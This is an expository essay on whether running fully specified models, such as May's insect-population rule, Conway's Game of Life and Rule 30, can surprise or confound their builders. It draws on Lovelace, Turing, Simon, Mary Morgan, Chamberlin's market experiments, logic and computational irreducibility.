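# Whether running a fully specified model can genuinely surprise its builders

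## What a fully specified model is, and why it seems unable to surprise

A fully specified model is one whose builders have written down all its rules and starting values, so that its behaviour follows from them. Scientists run such models on computers to study storms, galaxies, epidemics and economies, and the results often surprise the builders. Philosophers of science disagree about how much this surprise matters. Some hold that a model can only yield what its builders put into it, while an experiment on real material can produce a result that no existing theory explains. Others reply that simulations have taught scientists unexpected things about the world. Some trained neural networks have also turned out to have abilities their builders did not foresee, which raises a related question.

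Computer simulation entered science in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). Doubts that a calculating machine can produce anything new are about a century older.

### A model computed step by step

A report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defines a model as a stand-in for some part of the world, in a form that people can easily work with and alter. Mathematical models represent that part of the world with equations. To specify such a model fully, a builder has to supply a rule of change, which gives the model's next state from its present one, starting values, which give its first state, and values for any constants in the rule.

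The ecologist Robert May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, discussed a model whose rule takes up one line. It describes insects that breed once a season and die before their offspring appear:

X(t+1) = a · X(t) · (1 − X(t))

Here X(t) is the size of the population in season t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a is a constant that measures how fast the insects multiply when they are scarce. When X is close to 0, the bracket is close to 1, and each season's population is about a times the previous one. As X rises, the bracket shrinks, and crowding holds down the next generation.

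If a is 2 and the population starts at 0.1, the next season's population is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. Putting 0.18 back into the rule gives 2 × 0.18 × 0.82, or 0.2952, and repeating this step gives the population for each later season. A program is a list of instructions for a computer to carry out such steps, and a run is one execution of the program from given starting values. Each column below shows a run of the same rule from the same starting population, with a different value of a.

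| Season | a = 2 | a = 3.2 | a = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.288 | 0.351 |
| 2 | 0.295 | 0.656 | 0.888 |
| 3 | 0.416 | 0.722 | 0.387 |
| 4 | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.735 | 0.271 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.771 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.752 | 0.690 |

Algebra shows that the population exactly replaces itself at a level of 1 − 1/a. For a = 2 that level is 0.5, and the run settles there. For a = 3.9 it is about 0.744, but the insects do not settle there, though a builder who stopped at the algebra might expect them to. May, who was gathering results that several people had found independently, reported that the population settles only while a lies between 1 and 3. Just above 3 it ends up alternating between two values, which for a = 3.2 are about 0.513 and 0.799. As a rises further the two values become four, then eight, and beyond about 3.57 there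 are starting values from which the sequence never repeats. Most work on such models, May noted, had looked for constant levels and tested how they responded to small disturbances, a method that can easily miss these cycles and non-repeating sequences.

### What the model is for

An ecologist who computes these columns wants to learn about insects. The object of study is what an investigator works on directly, in this case a program. The target is the part of the world that the investigation is meant to explain, say, a pest in an orchard. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, applies the same terms to laboratory work and points out that one object can have several targets. For example, biologists who kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks for tens of thousands of generations drew conclusions from them about disease-causing bacteria in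 the wild and about sudden bursts of change in the fossil record.

Parke also distinguishes a narrow use of the word "simulation", for studies of computer models that change over time, from a broad use that also covers model aeroplanes in wind tunnels. The puzzle about surprise arises for simulations in the narrow sense. The air in a wind tunnel behaves like air even if our theory of it is wrong, whereas a computer model follows only the rules in its program.

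Engineers check a simulation in two ways. Verification assesses how accurately the program solves the model's equations, and validation assesses how well the model fits its target for the intended use. A reader can verify the first few rows of the table by hand, but validating the model would require counting insects under the right conditions. *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives the example of a city traffic model, which engineers should compare with data from rush hour and not from a quiet Sunday morning. A program can pass one check and fail the other. For example, the arithmetic in the column for a = 3.9 may be perfect even if no insect population has ever behaved that way.

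The insect model moves in whole seasons, so a computer can follow its rule almost exactly. Many models in physics and engineering instead use equations for continuous change, which a computer can usually only approximate, for instance by replacing smooth change with many small jumps, as the National Academies explain. The program, including its approximations, then determines the output, which may differ from what the builders' equations imply. In practice, the two checks can't always be neatly separated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Eric Winsberg that modellers sometimes choose their equations partly to cancel out errors introduced by the method of computing, so it is hard to tell whether a good result supports the equations or the method.

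### The argument that nothing new can come out

With these terms in place, the puzzle is short.

1. The builders chose the rule of change and the starting values.
2. The rule and the starting values fix everything that happens in the run.
3. So the outcome contains nothing that the builders did not put in.

Both premises hold for the insect model. Anyone who reruns it with a = 3.9 and a starting value of 0.1 will get 0.888 in season 2. The premises also hold for most models that use random numbers, because the computer usually produces those numbers by another rule from another starting value, and the builders supply both.

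The problem is that "put in" is ambiguous. The person who wrote down the rule, the constant 3.9 and the population 0.1 also put in the crash to 0.271 in season 5, in the sense that the crash follows from what they wrote. But nobody needs to have had the crash in mind, and surprise depends on what people have in mind. The claim that the outcome cannot surprise anyone follows from the third line only with the further premise that whoever lays down a set of assumptions thereby knows what follows from them.

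People usually trace this line of thought to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

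Lovelace came close to saying in the notes that people would not know the engine's results in advance, though she did not mention surprise. She stressed that the engine could solve a formula nobody had yet worked out, provided that somebody knew the series of operations. Her example of work that people do badly by hand was calculating the motion of the moon. Of about 295 coefficients in the published calculations, fourteen differed in sign from one astronomer to another, and only 101 agreed exactly in sign and amount. She also imagined inventing laws arbitrarily and setting the engine to work on them, to get numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". This fairly describes much of modern simulation, though Lovelace expected little from it beyond "philosophical amusement".

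### Turing's reply

The remark became an argument about surprise a century later. The mathematician Alan Turing took it from a book by Douglas Hartree, another computing pioneer. *Lady Lovelace's Objection* (Gonçalves) reconstructs the two men's dispute, between 1946 and 1951, over what digital computers were and might become. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered several versions of the objection. One was that a machine can never do anything really new. He answered that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow from what others had taught them. He preferred the version that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it directly: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency."

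Turing said that machines surprised him because he did not calculate enough to know what to expect, or because he calculated in a hurry and took risks. He might assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, forget that he had assumed it, and be surprised when the experiment came out otherwise.

Turing did not think this would silence a critic, who would probably say that such surprises come from a creative mental act by the person and do the machine no credit. He replied first that this objection is about consciousness rather than surprise, and he had dealt with consciousness earlier in the paper. His second reply was that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative mental act when the source is "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". If the need for that act disqualified machines as sources of surprise, it would disqualify other people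 as well.

That answer works against the critic Turing had in mind, who wanted to deny machines credit for thinking. It works less well against someone who asks what a scientist learns from the surprise, because Turing's own examples come from skipped or careless calculation, and he could have avoided them with more patience. His diagnosis of the error behind the objection applies more widely. He wrote that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to assume that as soon as someone learns a fact, all its consequences come to mind with it. The puzzle depends on this unstated assumption, which credits people with what philosophers call logical omniscience. Turing allowed that the assumption is often useful, but it is false, and people who forget this go on to suppose that there is no merit in merely working out consequences from data and general principles.

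In the same paper, Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next one. His challenge was for outsiders who had never seen the program, whereas the builders of a fully specified model have the program in front of them, so their surprise is harder to explain.

### Simon's question

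Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, asked in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996; first published in 1969), "How can a simulation ever tell us anything that we do not already know?" People who ask this usually imply that it can't, for two reasons: a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it, and a computer can do only what it is programmed to do. Simon accepted both claims but denied that they settle the question.

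His more obvious answer is close to Turing's. Even when people have correct premises, they may find it very hard to work out what those premises imply. All correct reasoning may be a great system of tautologies, "but only God can make direct use of that fact". His example was weather prediction, where meteorologists already know the equations that govern the air locally but need the computer to work out what a vast number of interacting variables will do from a complicated starting state.

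On this account, the value of a run depends on how hard its results are to reach by other means, and Simon judged particular models this way. The economist A. W. Phillips built a hydraulic machine, the Moniac, to simulate a national economy. Simon thought it was useful for teaching, but an economist could easily get the same results from simple equations. Likewise, the algebra immediately gives the final level in the table's column for a = 2.

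The subtler answer deals with systems that scientists understand poorly. Scientists usually want to predict only a few properties of a system, and those properties may depend almost entirely on how its parts are organised. A modeller then needs to get right only the inner structure that affects those properties. Engineers can design a safe bridge without a settled theory of elementary particles, and chemists knew a great deal about molecules before anyone had a theory of the atom.

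This point bears on validation, because it explains how a rough model can still fit its target, so its results are worth having. It doesn't explain why the results should be news to the person who wrote the model. To explain that, Simon still has to rely on the point that consequences are hard to find. A critic who follows Lovelace can accept all of this and still say that the builders have only found out what they had already committed themselves to.

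Simon's evidence from computing suggests that a system can surprise the people who designed it, but it doesn't quite fit the case of a fully specified model. When engineers first built time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once, most of their predictions of performance were "startlingly inaccurate", and they had to build the systems and watch them to understand them. Although the engineers had written every instruction, the users' demands came from outside, so some of what the engineers learned was about people rather than the consequences of their own design.

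Turing and Simon establish that builders can be surprised, and that working out the consequences of a model takes real work. They leave open whether the surprise is more than the builders' ignorance of what their own assumptions imply. They also leave open whether a model can ever confound its builders as an experiment can. *Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) uses "confound" for results that are not only unexpected but also impossible to explain with existing theory.

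## Surprise and confoundment: Mary Morgan's distinction

Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, first drew the contrast between surprise and confoundment in a book chapter, *Experiments without material intervention* (2003). In the 2005 paper she used it to defend laboratory experiments to economists, who she thought had been too distrustful of experiments and too ready to rely on models.

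Morgan counts work with models as a kind of experiment. Economists change a model's assumptions and see what follows, which helps them develop their theories and find the limits of those theories. But a modeller builds an artificial world out of mathematics, while an experimenter brings part of the real world, people making economic decisions, into a laboratory. Morgan argues that because the laboratory experiment is made of the same material as the world, it supports conclusions about the world more strongly than a model does. She also argues that experiments can produce a kind of result that models cannot.

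### Why a model can only surprise

Her argument about models runs as follows.

1. The economist who builds a model knows what went into it.
2. Those ingredients set the limits of the model's behaviour.
3. So the economist can trace any result, however unexpected, back to the model and explain it from there.
4. A result confounds people only if it surprises them and they cannot explain it within the given theory.
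5. So a model can surprise its builder but cannot confound anyone.

Morgan does not assume that builders know the consequences of their model, so she avoids the mistake Turing diagnosed. She allows that the limits on a model may be opaque to the person who set them, and she thinks economists use models precisely to find out what the models imply. Her argument requires only that builders know the ingredients and can in principle explain the results afterwards.

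The crash in season 5 of the insect model's run with a = 3.9 may startle a builder. But the population in season 4 was 0.925, so the rule multiplies 3.9 by 0.925 and then by only 0.075, and crowding wipes out most of the next generation. The crash is therefore a mere surprise, meaning an unexpected result that people can explain from the model or from accepted theory.

### What experiments add

The other half of Morgan's case concerns the people who take part in experiments, who can do things that neither the theory nor the rules of the experiment determine. She thinks a good design has to leave them this freedom. If the design fixes their behaviour completely, no unexpected pattern can appear, and the experiment cannot really confirm a theory because its results could not have contradicted it.

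Morgan uses the philosopher Ian Hacking's notion of a phenomenon to describe the patterns that appear. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking argued that experimenters create and stabilise phenomena as well as test theories. A phenomenon in this sense is a noteworthy event that happens regularly under definite circumstances. For Morgan, such a regularity is noteworthy because it does not fit current theoretical accounts but is orderly enough that people want to describe and explain it. She adds that nature contributes the regularity and experimenters bring it out by repeating the experiment, so they do not simply invent phenomena.

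One of her examples is preference reversal. Many people prefer a bet with a likely small prize to one with an unlikely large prize, but when asked to name a selling price for each bet, they often put the higher price on the second. Standard theory assumes that people rank options consistently, so they should put the higher price on the bet they prefer. Her other example is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Self-interested players should betray each other in a single round, yet many people cooperate.

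Experimenters first suspect that such results are artefacts of the design, perhaps because the subjects misunderstood the instructions or the prizes were too small. They repeat the experiment with many other subjects and slightly different designs, hoping the pattern will go away. If it persists, Morgan writes, they begin trying to explain it rather than remove it. She observes that this change happens faster in seminars and conference discussions than in journals, but the profession eventually accepts the pattern as a new phenomenon.

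Morgan says that such patterns "at first confound the profession". The words "at first" imply that confoundment can end. Whether a result confounds people depends on the theory they have at the time, so a result that baffles one generation may be a textbook exercise for the next.

### Chamberlin's classroom market

Morgan's main example is a set of classroom experiments that the economist Edward Chamberlin published in 1948. Chamberlin gave each of his Harvard students a card that made them a buyer or seller of one unit of a good. The card also set a reservation price, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. The students then walked around and bargained in pairs.

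Chamberlin took the numbers on the cards from a supply and demand model that the students did not know. At the model's equilibrium price, buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. Standard theory predicted that the students would trade about that many units at about that price.

Alvin Roth (1995), in *The Handbook of Experimental Economics*, gives the results for Chamberlin's 46 markets. Sales were above the equilibrium quantity in 42 of them and equal to it in the other four. The average price was below equilibrium in 39 markets and above it in seven. According to Morgan, these results startled Chamberlin enough to make him doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium, a fundamental assumption of his field.

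Morgan treats the high sales and the low prices together. Berczi (1979) reports in *Chamberlin's Experimental Markets Revisited* that both surprised Chamberlin but that he found only the high sales explainable, so in Morgan's terms only the low prices confounded him.

In *Experimental Markets and Chamberlin's Excess Trading Conjecture*, Bergstrom (2004) uses an example market with four kinds of trader to show how the high sales can arise.

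| Trader | Number | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|
| High-value buyers | 8 | $40 |
| Low-value buyers | 16 | $20 |
| Low-cost sellers | 16 | $10 |
| High-cost sellers | 8 | $30 |

The equilibrium price is $20, and 16 units change hands. The high-cost sellers sell nothing, because their cost is $30. But students who bargain in pairs see no common price. If a high-cost seller meets a high-value buyer, they can agree on $35 and both gain. A low-cost seller who might have sold to that buyer can still sell to a low-value buyer for $15, so the market has one more sale than in equilibrium.

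Bergstrom works out what happens if chance alone decides who meets whom. All 16 low-cost sellers make a sale, because every buyer is willing to pay more than $10. Each meeting between a high-cost seller and a high-value buyer adds another sale. There is a more than 98% chance that the total exceeds 16, and the most likely total is 19. This explanation only requires traders to accept any deal that profits them, as economists usually assume they do. Chamberlin used a numerical example to make a similar point.

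He had no comparable explanation for the low prices. According to Berczi, he eventually assumed that his students' behaviour was biased. Berczi tested this by replacing the students with a computer program that treated buyers and sellers impartially. Sales were again well above equilibrium, but average prices were close to it.

The program thus reproduced the result that Chamberlin could explain but not the one he couldn't. We would expect this from Morgan's account, since the program contained only what Berczi had put into it, and the students brought something else. The run also gave economists a reason to think that bargaining in pairs does not push prices down by itself. But an impartial program could not show what the students had done to push them down, so someone would have to study people to find out.

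### Experiments that cannot confound

This argument applies whether the investigator uses a laboratory or a computer. If Chamberlin had told his students to trade only at the equilibrium price, they would have confirmed the theory, but he would have learned nothing about markets. Morgan calls such subjects over-tamed, and says that an experimenter who over-tames them may still be surprised but cannot be confounded. She thinks the danger is greatest when experimenters use a model to control an experiment, because the subjects may then just act out the model. For any design, she recommends asking, "Where is the potential for independent action in the experiment?"

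Chamberlin's own design controlled the results slightly too much. His markets never had fewer sales than in equilibrium, which Bergstrom traces to a practice Chamberlin described in a footnote. In four or five of the 46 markets, trading stopped while a buyer and a seller could still have made a deal. Chamberlin ruled that they had traded, at a price halfway between their two cards, reasoning that they would have found each other with more time.

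Bergstrom proved that under such a rule sales cannot fall below the equilibrium quantity, if there is only one such quantity. In equilibrium, every buyer who trades values the good at more than it costs any seller who trades. If there were fewer sales, at least one of these buyers and one of these sellers would be left over, and they could still make a profitable deal. Chamberlin's rule would have counted that deal as made. When Bergstrom and his colleague Eugene Kwok examined similar markets in 31 classrooms, sales often exceeded the equilibrium quantity but fell short of it in a few classrooms.

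Chamberlin's main finding holds even without the rule, which added a single sale in at most five markets. At least 37 of the 46 would still have had too many sales. But the rule shows that a design can determine one feature of the results in advance and leave others open. Chamberlin could learn from the prices and from how far sales exceeded equilibrium, but not from the fact that sales never fell below it.

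An experiment can agree with theory without being over-tamed. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments with a different set of trading rules, the double auction, in which buyers and sellers make public bids and offers that anyone can accept. Roth reports that prices and quantities quickly approached equilibrium when Smith repeated the market with the same cards. Smith's traders could have bid otherwise, so their convergence was a real finding. It also limited the scope of Chamberlin's doubt, since it showed that some markets do tend towards equilibrium and that the trading rules make a difference.

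Modellers can make a similar mistake by building so much observed behaviour into a model that it is bound to match the observations. Morgan calls this "built-in justification", a term she borrows from Marcel Boumans, a historian and philosopher of economics. She thinks these modellers limit even their chance of surprise.

### Beisbart and the ether

Morgan's talk of freedom suits experiments on people, who can decide not to do what an economist expects. It is less clear what freedom would mean for a beam of light. In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart (2017) extends her argument to physics and computer simulation, and replaces freedom with a condition he calls "no over-control". An investigation is over-controlled if the assumptions needed to set it up and describe it already imply its result.

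This condition concerns logic rather than physical causes. In a deterministic world, the set-up of an experiment and the laws of nature together fix what will happen, but the experimenter does not have to know or assume those laws. Beisbart gives the example of a physicist who knows the equations that govern a fluid but cannot solve them, and so observes the real fluid instead. Someone who had never heard of the equations could do the same experiment, but a programmer who wants to simulate the fluid has to put the equations into the program.

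His main illustration is the experiment that Albert Michelson first carried out in 1881 and repeated with Edward Morley in 1887. Physicists then believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and that the Earth moves through this medium. Michelson and Morley split a beam of light, sent the two halves along arms at right angles to each other and brought them back together. If c is the speed of light through the ether, v the speed of the Earth through it and L the length of each arm, the journeys out and back should take these times:

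- along the Earth's motion: (2L/c) ÷ (1 − v²/c²)
- across the Earth's motion: (2L/c) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

The journey along the direction of motion takes longer unless v is zero. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. The difference should therefore be tiny, but the apparatus was sensitive enough to detect it. Michelson and Morley did not find the difference they expected.

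A physicist of the time who wanted to simulate the experiment would have had to choose, at least implicitly, a value for v, the Earth's speed through the ether. With v set to 30 kilometres a second, the program would have produced the expected difference. With v set to zero, it would have produced no difference, but only because the programmer had already assumed that answer. The builders of the real apparatus did not have to choose a value for v.

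Beisbart agrees that the results of a simulation are often unforeseeable in practice, but he argues that they still follow from its assumptions. Scientists trust the output because they trust the assumptions, and this makes sense only if they think the output follows from them. He thinks random numbers make little difference, because scientists usually make sure that random fluctuations are too small to affect the results they care about.

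Beisbart concludes that a simulation alone cannot refute a set of assumptions the way an experiment can. He describes a cosmologist who assumes a distribution of matter in the early universe, simulates how galaxies form and gets a universe unlike ours. The cosmologist rightly gives up the assumption, but needs observations of real galaxies to do so. A simulation can also count against a rival theory, but only if scientists have independent reasons to trust the model.

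The ether example supports this conclusion well, but it gives less support to the claim that a simulation can never confound anyone, because a single assumption that the programmer has to make settles the answer almost directly. Most simulations combine many assumptions, and their builders may be unable to explain the result even though each assumption is familiar.

### Traceable and unexplainable

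Morgan's wording combines two tests, one of traceability and one of explanation. She says that results from a model can be "traced back to, and re-explained in terms of, the model", and that a confounding result is unexplainable "within the given realm of theory". A result passes the traceability test if it follows from what the builder wrote down. The explanation test depends on what theory people have, so its answer may change when the theory does.

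The high sales in Chamberlin's experiment show that a result can be explainable without being traceable to the design. The cards and rules did not force his students to make extra deals, but ordinary assumptions about self-interested traders explain why they made them. Morgan's conclusion about models depends on a different claim, that the given theory can explain any result traceable to a model.

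Her own account of how economists build models makes this less obvious. With the philosopher Margaret Morrison, she has argued that model builders draw not only on theory but also on data, analogies and mathematical forms, some of which they choose for convenience. Someone who traces a strange result to its source may therefore find an ingredient that was not part of the theory. Morgan could reply that the builder chose that ingredient too, and that the result stops seeming strange once the builder has identified it. Parke, Boumans and the philosopher Adrian Currie have disputed her conclusion that only experiments can confound.

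Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. For the insect model with a = 3.9, anyone can trace each season's population back to the one before by hand. If that is all an explanation requires, every result that follows from a model is explainable, and no model can confound anyone. But an ecologist who has checked every multiplication may still not understand why the population never settles down.

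## Why knowing the rules is not knowing the outcome

Before running the insect model with a = 3.9, an ecologist has already written down everything that determines the population in season 5, but does not know that it will be 0.271. Similarly, a person can accept a set of premises without having drawn the conclusions that follow from them. Philosophers were arguing about whether such conclusions can surprise anyone well before scientists had electronic computers.

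### Surprise in logic

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) that "there can never be surprises in logic". He meant propositions such as "it is raining or it is not raining", which are true whatever the world is like. People can work out that they are true from the symbols alone, so he thought people could describe all such propositions in advance.

You can always find out whether a sentence built with "and", "or" and "not" is logically true by listing every combination of truth and falsehood for its basic sentences and checking whether the whole comes out true each time. But every extra basic sentence doubles the list. Ten of them need 1,024 lines, and sixty need more than a billion billion. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in the 1930s that no method settles every case if the sentences also contain "all" and "some". Someone may therefore know exactly what makes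 a sentence logically true without knowing whether a given sentence is.

The logician John Corcoran, in *Surprises in logic*, accuses Wittgenstein of overlooking that surprise is personal. Saying that logic holds surprises means that logicians experience them, and they plainly do. Corcoran also thinks Wittgenstein confused the necessity of a proposition with a logician's certainty about it. He argues that facts demonstrate nothing by themselves, because people have to do the demonstrating.

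*The Value of Surprise in Science* (French and Murphy, 2021) quotes a later remark in which Wittgenstein took a different view. He wrote that it is appropriate to be surprised by how an experiment turns out, but that anyone surprised by a proof has not understood it yet. He thus accepted that proofs surprise people, but treated their surprise as a sign of confusion. Platonists, who believe in a mathematical reality independent of us, see surprise more favourably. According to *Wittgenstein on Surprise in Mathematics*, it is a large part of their case, along with the fact that mathematical facts hold whether or not we want them to.

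The later remark fits a proof that a person can take in as a whole, since rereading it may well remove the surprise. But some proofs are too long for anyone to keep all the steps in mind, as French and Murphy report another philosopher saying. The remark fits these less well, because a reader can accept every step and still find the conclusion strange.

### The scandal of deduction

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called logicians' failure to explain how anyone can learn anything from a valid inference the "scandal of deduction". On a standard theory, a statement carries information by ruling out possibilities. Suppose a key is in a red, blue or green box, and you learn that it is not in the red or blue one. You can infer that it is in the green box, but the premises already ruled out the other two, so on this theory the conclusion adds no information.

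That seems right for three boxes, but the theory implies the same about the longest proof in mathematics and about the insect model. The rule, the constant and the starting value allow only one population in season 5, so the theory implies that the ecologist learns nothing from the run.

In *The Scandal of Deduction and Aristotle's Method for Discovering Syllogisms*, Duncombe sets out the problem as a short argument. If an argument is valid, its conclusion is not new, and if its conclusion is not new, the argument is not useful, so no valid argument is useful. Modern philosophers have mostly attacked the first premise. Duncombe thinks Aristotle would instead have rejected the second and said that an argument can be useful without a new conclusion. That answer may suit a scientist who uses a model to see how a familiar pattern arises, but the ecologist did not have the number 0.271 beforehand.

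Hintikka's own solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Some descriptions of the world contain contradictions that only long reasoning can expose. For "surface information", Hintikka counted these descriptions as possibilities until their contradictions were exposed, so deduction can increase this kind of information. He excluded them from the start when defining "depth information". In *The Scandal of Deduction*, Sequoiah-Grayson (2008) reconstructed this proposal and concluded that Hintikka was right about the problem but that his distinction does not help measure the information a deduction yields.

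The same picture of information leads to logical omniscience, the idealisation that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. If knowing something means having ruled out the alternatives, someone who knows the premises of a valid argument has ruled out every case in which the conclusion is false, and so knows the conclusion too. No person or computer meets this standard.

Turing rejected this idealisation, and the puzzle about models depends on it. Rejecting it explains how builders can be surprised, but not whether a careful builder could have avoided the surprise, as Turing could have avoided his. That depends on how hard the consequence is to work out. The calculation may be too long for a person, there may be no method much quicker than going through every step, or there may be no general procedure that answers the question.

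### Long calculations and short cuts

A calculation may be long only because the method is slow. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, gives the example of a colony that starts from one bacterium, in which every bacterium divides in two each generation and none dies. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation n, which is more than a billion for 30 generations. A program that doubles the total each time needs 30 steps. The formula 2ⁿ gives the answer directly, without working out the generations in between. A similar formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any moment without following each swing.

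The insect model has such a formula when a is 2. Write Y for 1 − 2X. A line of algebra shows that the rule then squares Y each season. A starting population of 0.1 makes Y equal to 0.8, so the population in season t is

X(t) = (1 − 0.8^(2^t)) / 2

For season 3 this gives (1 − 0.8⁸) / 2, or 0.416, as in the table of runs. The formula also explains why the population settles at 0.5, since repeated squaring drives 0.8 towards zero.

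Nobody has found a comparable formula for a = 3.9. Irregularity alone does not rule one out, because a formula exists for a = 4, where the population also never settles or repeats. If the starting population is sin²(θ), the population in season t is sin²(2^t · θ).

Some calculations are too long for a person even with the best known method. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check a very large number of cases. The philosopher Mark Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, cites this proof as one that a person could work through in principle but not in practice. A faster or more patient reasoner could do it in practice too.

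### The Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and all cells change together at each step:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

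These rules and a starting pattern make a fully specified model. A simple starting pattern is three live cells in a row, with all the cells around them dead. The table gives the number of live neighbours for each cell in and around the row, with the live cells in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle row | 1 | **1** | **2** | **1** | 1 |
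| Bottom row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die. The centre cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the centre have three each, so they come alive. No other dead cell has exactly three. The result is a vertical line of three cells, and by the same counting, the next step restores the horizontal line.

This pattern is a blinker. After working out two steps by hand, anyone can say what it will look like after a million without calculating the rest, because it is horizontal after every even number of steps.

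The R-pentomino in the Game of Life starts with five live cells. Three form a vertical line, one is to the right of the top cell, and one is to the left of the middle cell. A person can work out by hand that there are six live cells after one step and seven after two. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) reports that after 100 steps there are five blocks, a blinker, a glider and some unstable clusters. A block is a two-by-two square that never changes, and a glider is a group of five cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. By step 150, two of the blocks have gone, there is a second glider, and the pattern is still growing irregularly.

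Some patterns grow for ever, such as glider guns, which send out new gliders at regular intervals. Bedau writes that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the R-pentomino's five starting cells will do the same is to run them. The pattern settles after 1,103 steps, and what remains, apart from the gliders that have escaped, fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells. From then on, the kind of reasoning that works for the blinker predicts everything that follows, but nobody has found a way to apply it to the five starting cells.

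### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find their outcome much more quickly than carrying out their steps. His favourite example, Rule 30, is simpler than Life. It starts with a row of cells that are all white except for one black cell, and produces a new row at each step. A new cell is black if exactly one of these statements is true: the cell above and to the left is black; the cell directly above, the cell above and to the right, or both are black.

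With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) recalls that he at first assumed such a simple rule would make a simple pattern. The left side shows some regularity, but the middle column looks random. It did not start to repeat in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 were black. According to *Rule 30*, on the website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, the software Mathematica used this rule for many years to produce random whole numbers.

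Finding the nth cell of that column by running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates. Wolfram offered a prize for establishing whether any method can do it in fewer than about n steps. He offered another for settling whether the column ever starts to repeat. According to the website, nobody can yet prove whether it does.

Irreducibility took some work to define precisely, because a program can avoid the exact steps of a process without taking a short cut. It might, for example, compute double each value and halve the last one. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) therefore call a process irreducible if every program that computes its nth state must also compute, for each earlier state, a value from which a brief calculation could recover that state. They proved that no program can compute the nth state of such a process faster than simulation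 does, where "faster" means that the time grows more slowly as n increases.

The theorem shows what follows if a process is irreducible, but not whether any process is. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, lists several likely candidates and says that a rigorous proof for any of them is out of reach. Whether any function is irreducible by his definition is an open mathematical problem.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes a stronger claim about Rule 110, a close relative of Rule 30 that can carry out any computation if it starts from the right row. The paper concludes that finding a cell far down the pattern requires simulating every step in order. But a system that can carry out any computation can also carry out easy ones, which may have shortcuts. The paper has better support for a narrower claim, that many prediction problems of this type belong to a class called P-complete.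 Computer scientists do not expect that dividing such problems among many processors would solve them much faster. A single processor might still reach the answer in fewer steps than the full simulation takes.

Wolfram himself gives a reason for caution. Until the 1990s, mathematicians widely assumed that nobody could compute the nth digit of π without computing all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do so, although his method still needs at least about n operations, so distant digits still take a lot of computation.

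### Questions that no procedure can answer

Some questions about long-run behavior are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop.

No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If someone had such a procedure, they could use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, the contrary program runs for ever, and if it wouldn't, the contrary program stops. Given its own text, the contrary program would then stop if and only if it runs for ever, which is impossible. The argument goes back to Turing's work in the 1930s.

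Conway showed that this result applies to Life by proving that Life can carry out any computation, though nothing in its rules about two or three neighbours suggests this. In his construction, glider guns produce streams of gliders that work as signals, and patterns called eaters destroy any glider that hits them. Clusters of guns and eaters can act as the logic gates "and", "or" and "not", which Conway showed how to combine into a universal computer that can run any program.

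A person can turn a program into a starting pattern whose outcome depends on whether the program stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given starting pattern eventually settles down would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. This has been proved, unlike the irreducibility of Rule 30.

The undecidability result concerns all starting patterns at once, and Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that many particular patterns may still be predictable, perhaps by several different methods. The blinker is one example. Anyone can also find out what a pattern looks like after 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. But running the model does not make an undecidable question decidable, because a pattern that is still changing after a billion steps may settle later or never.

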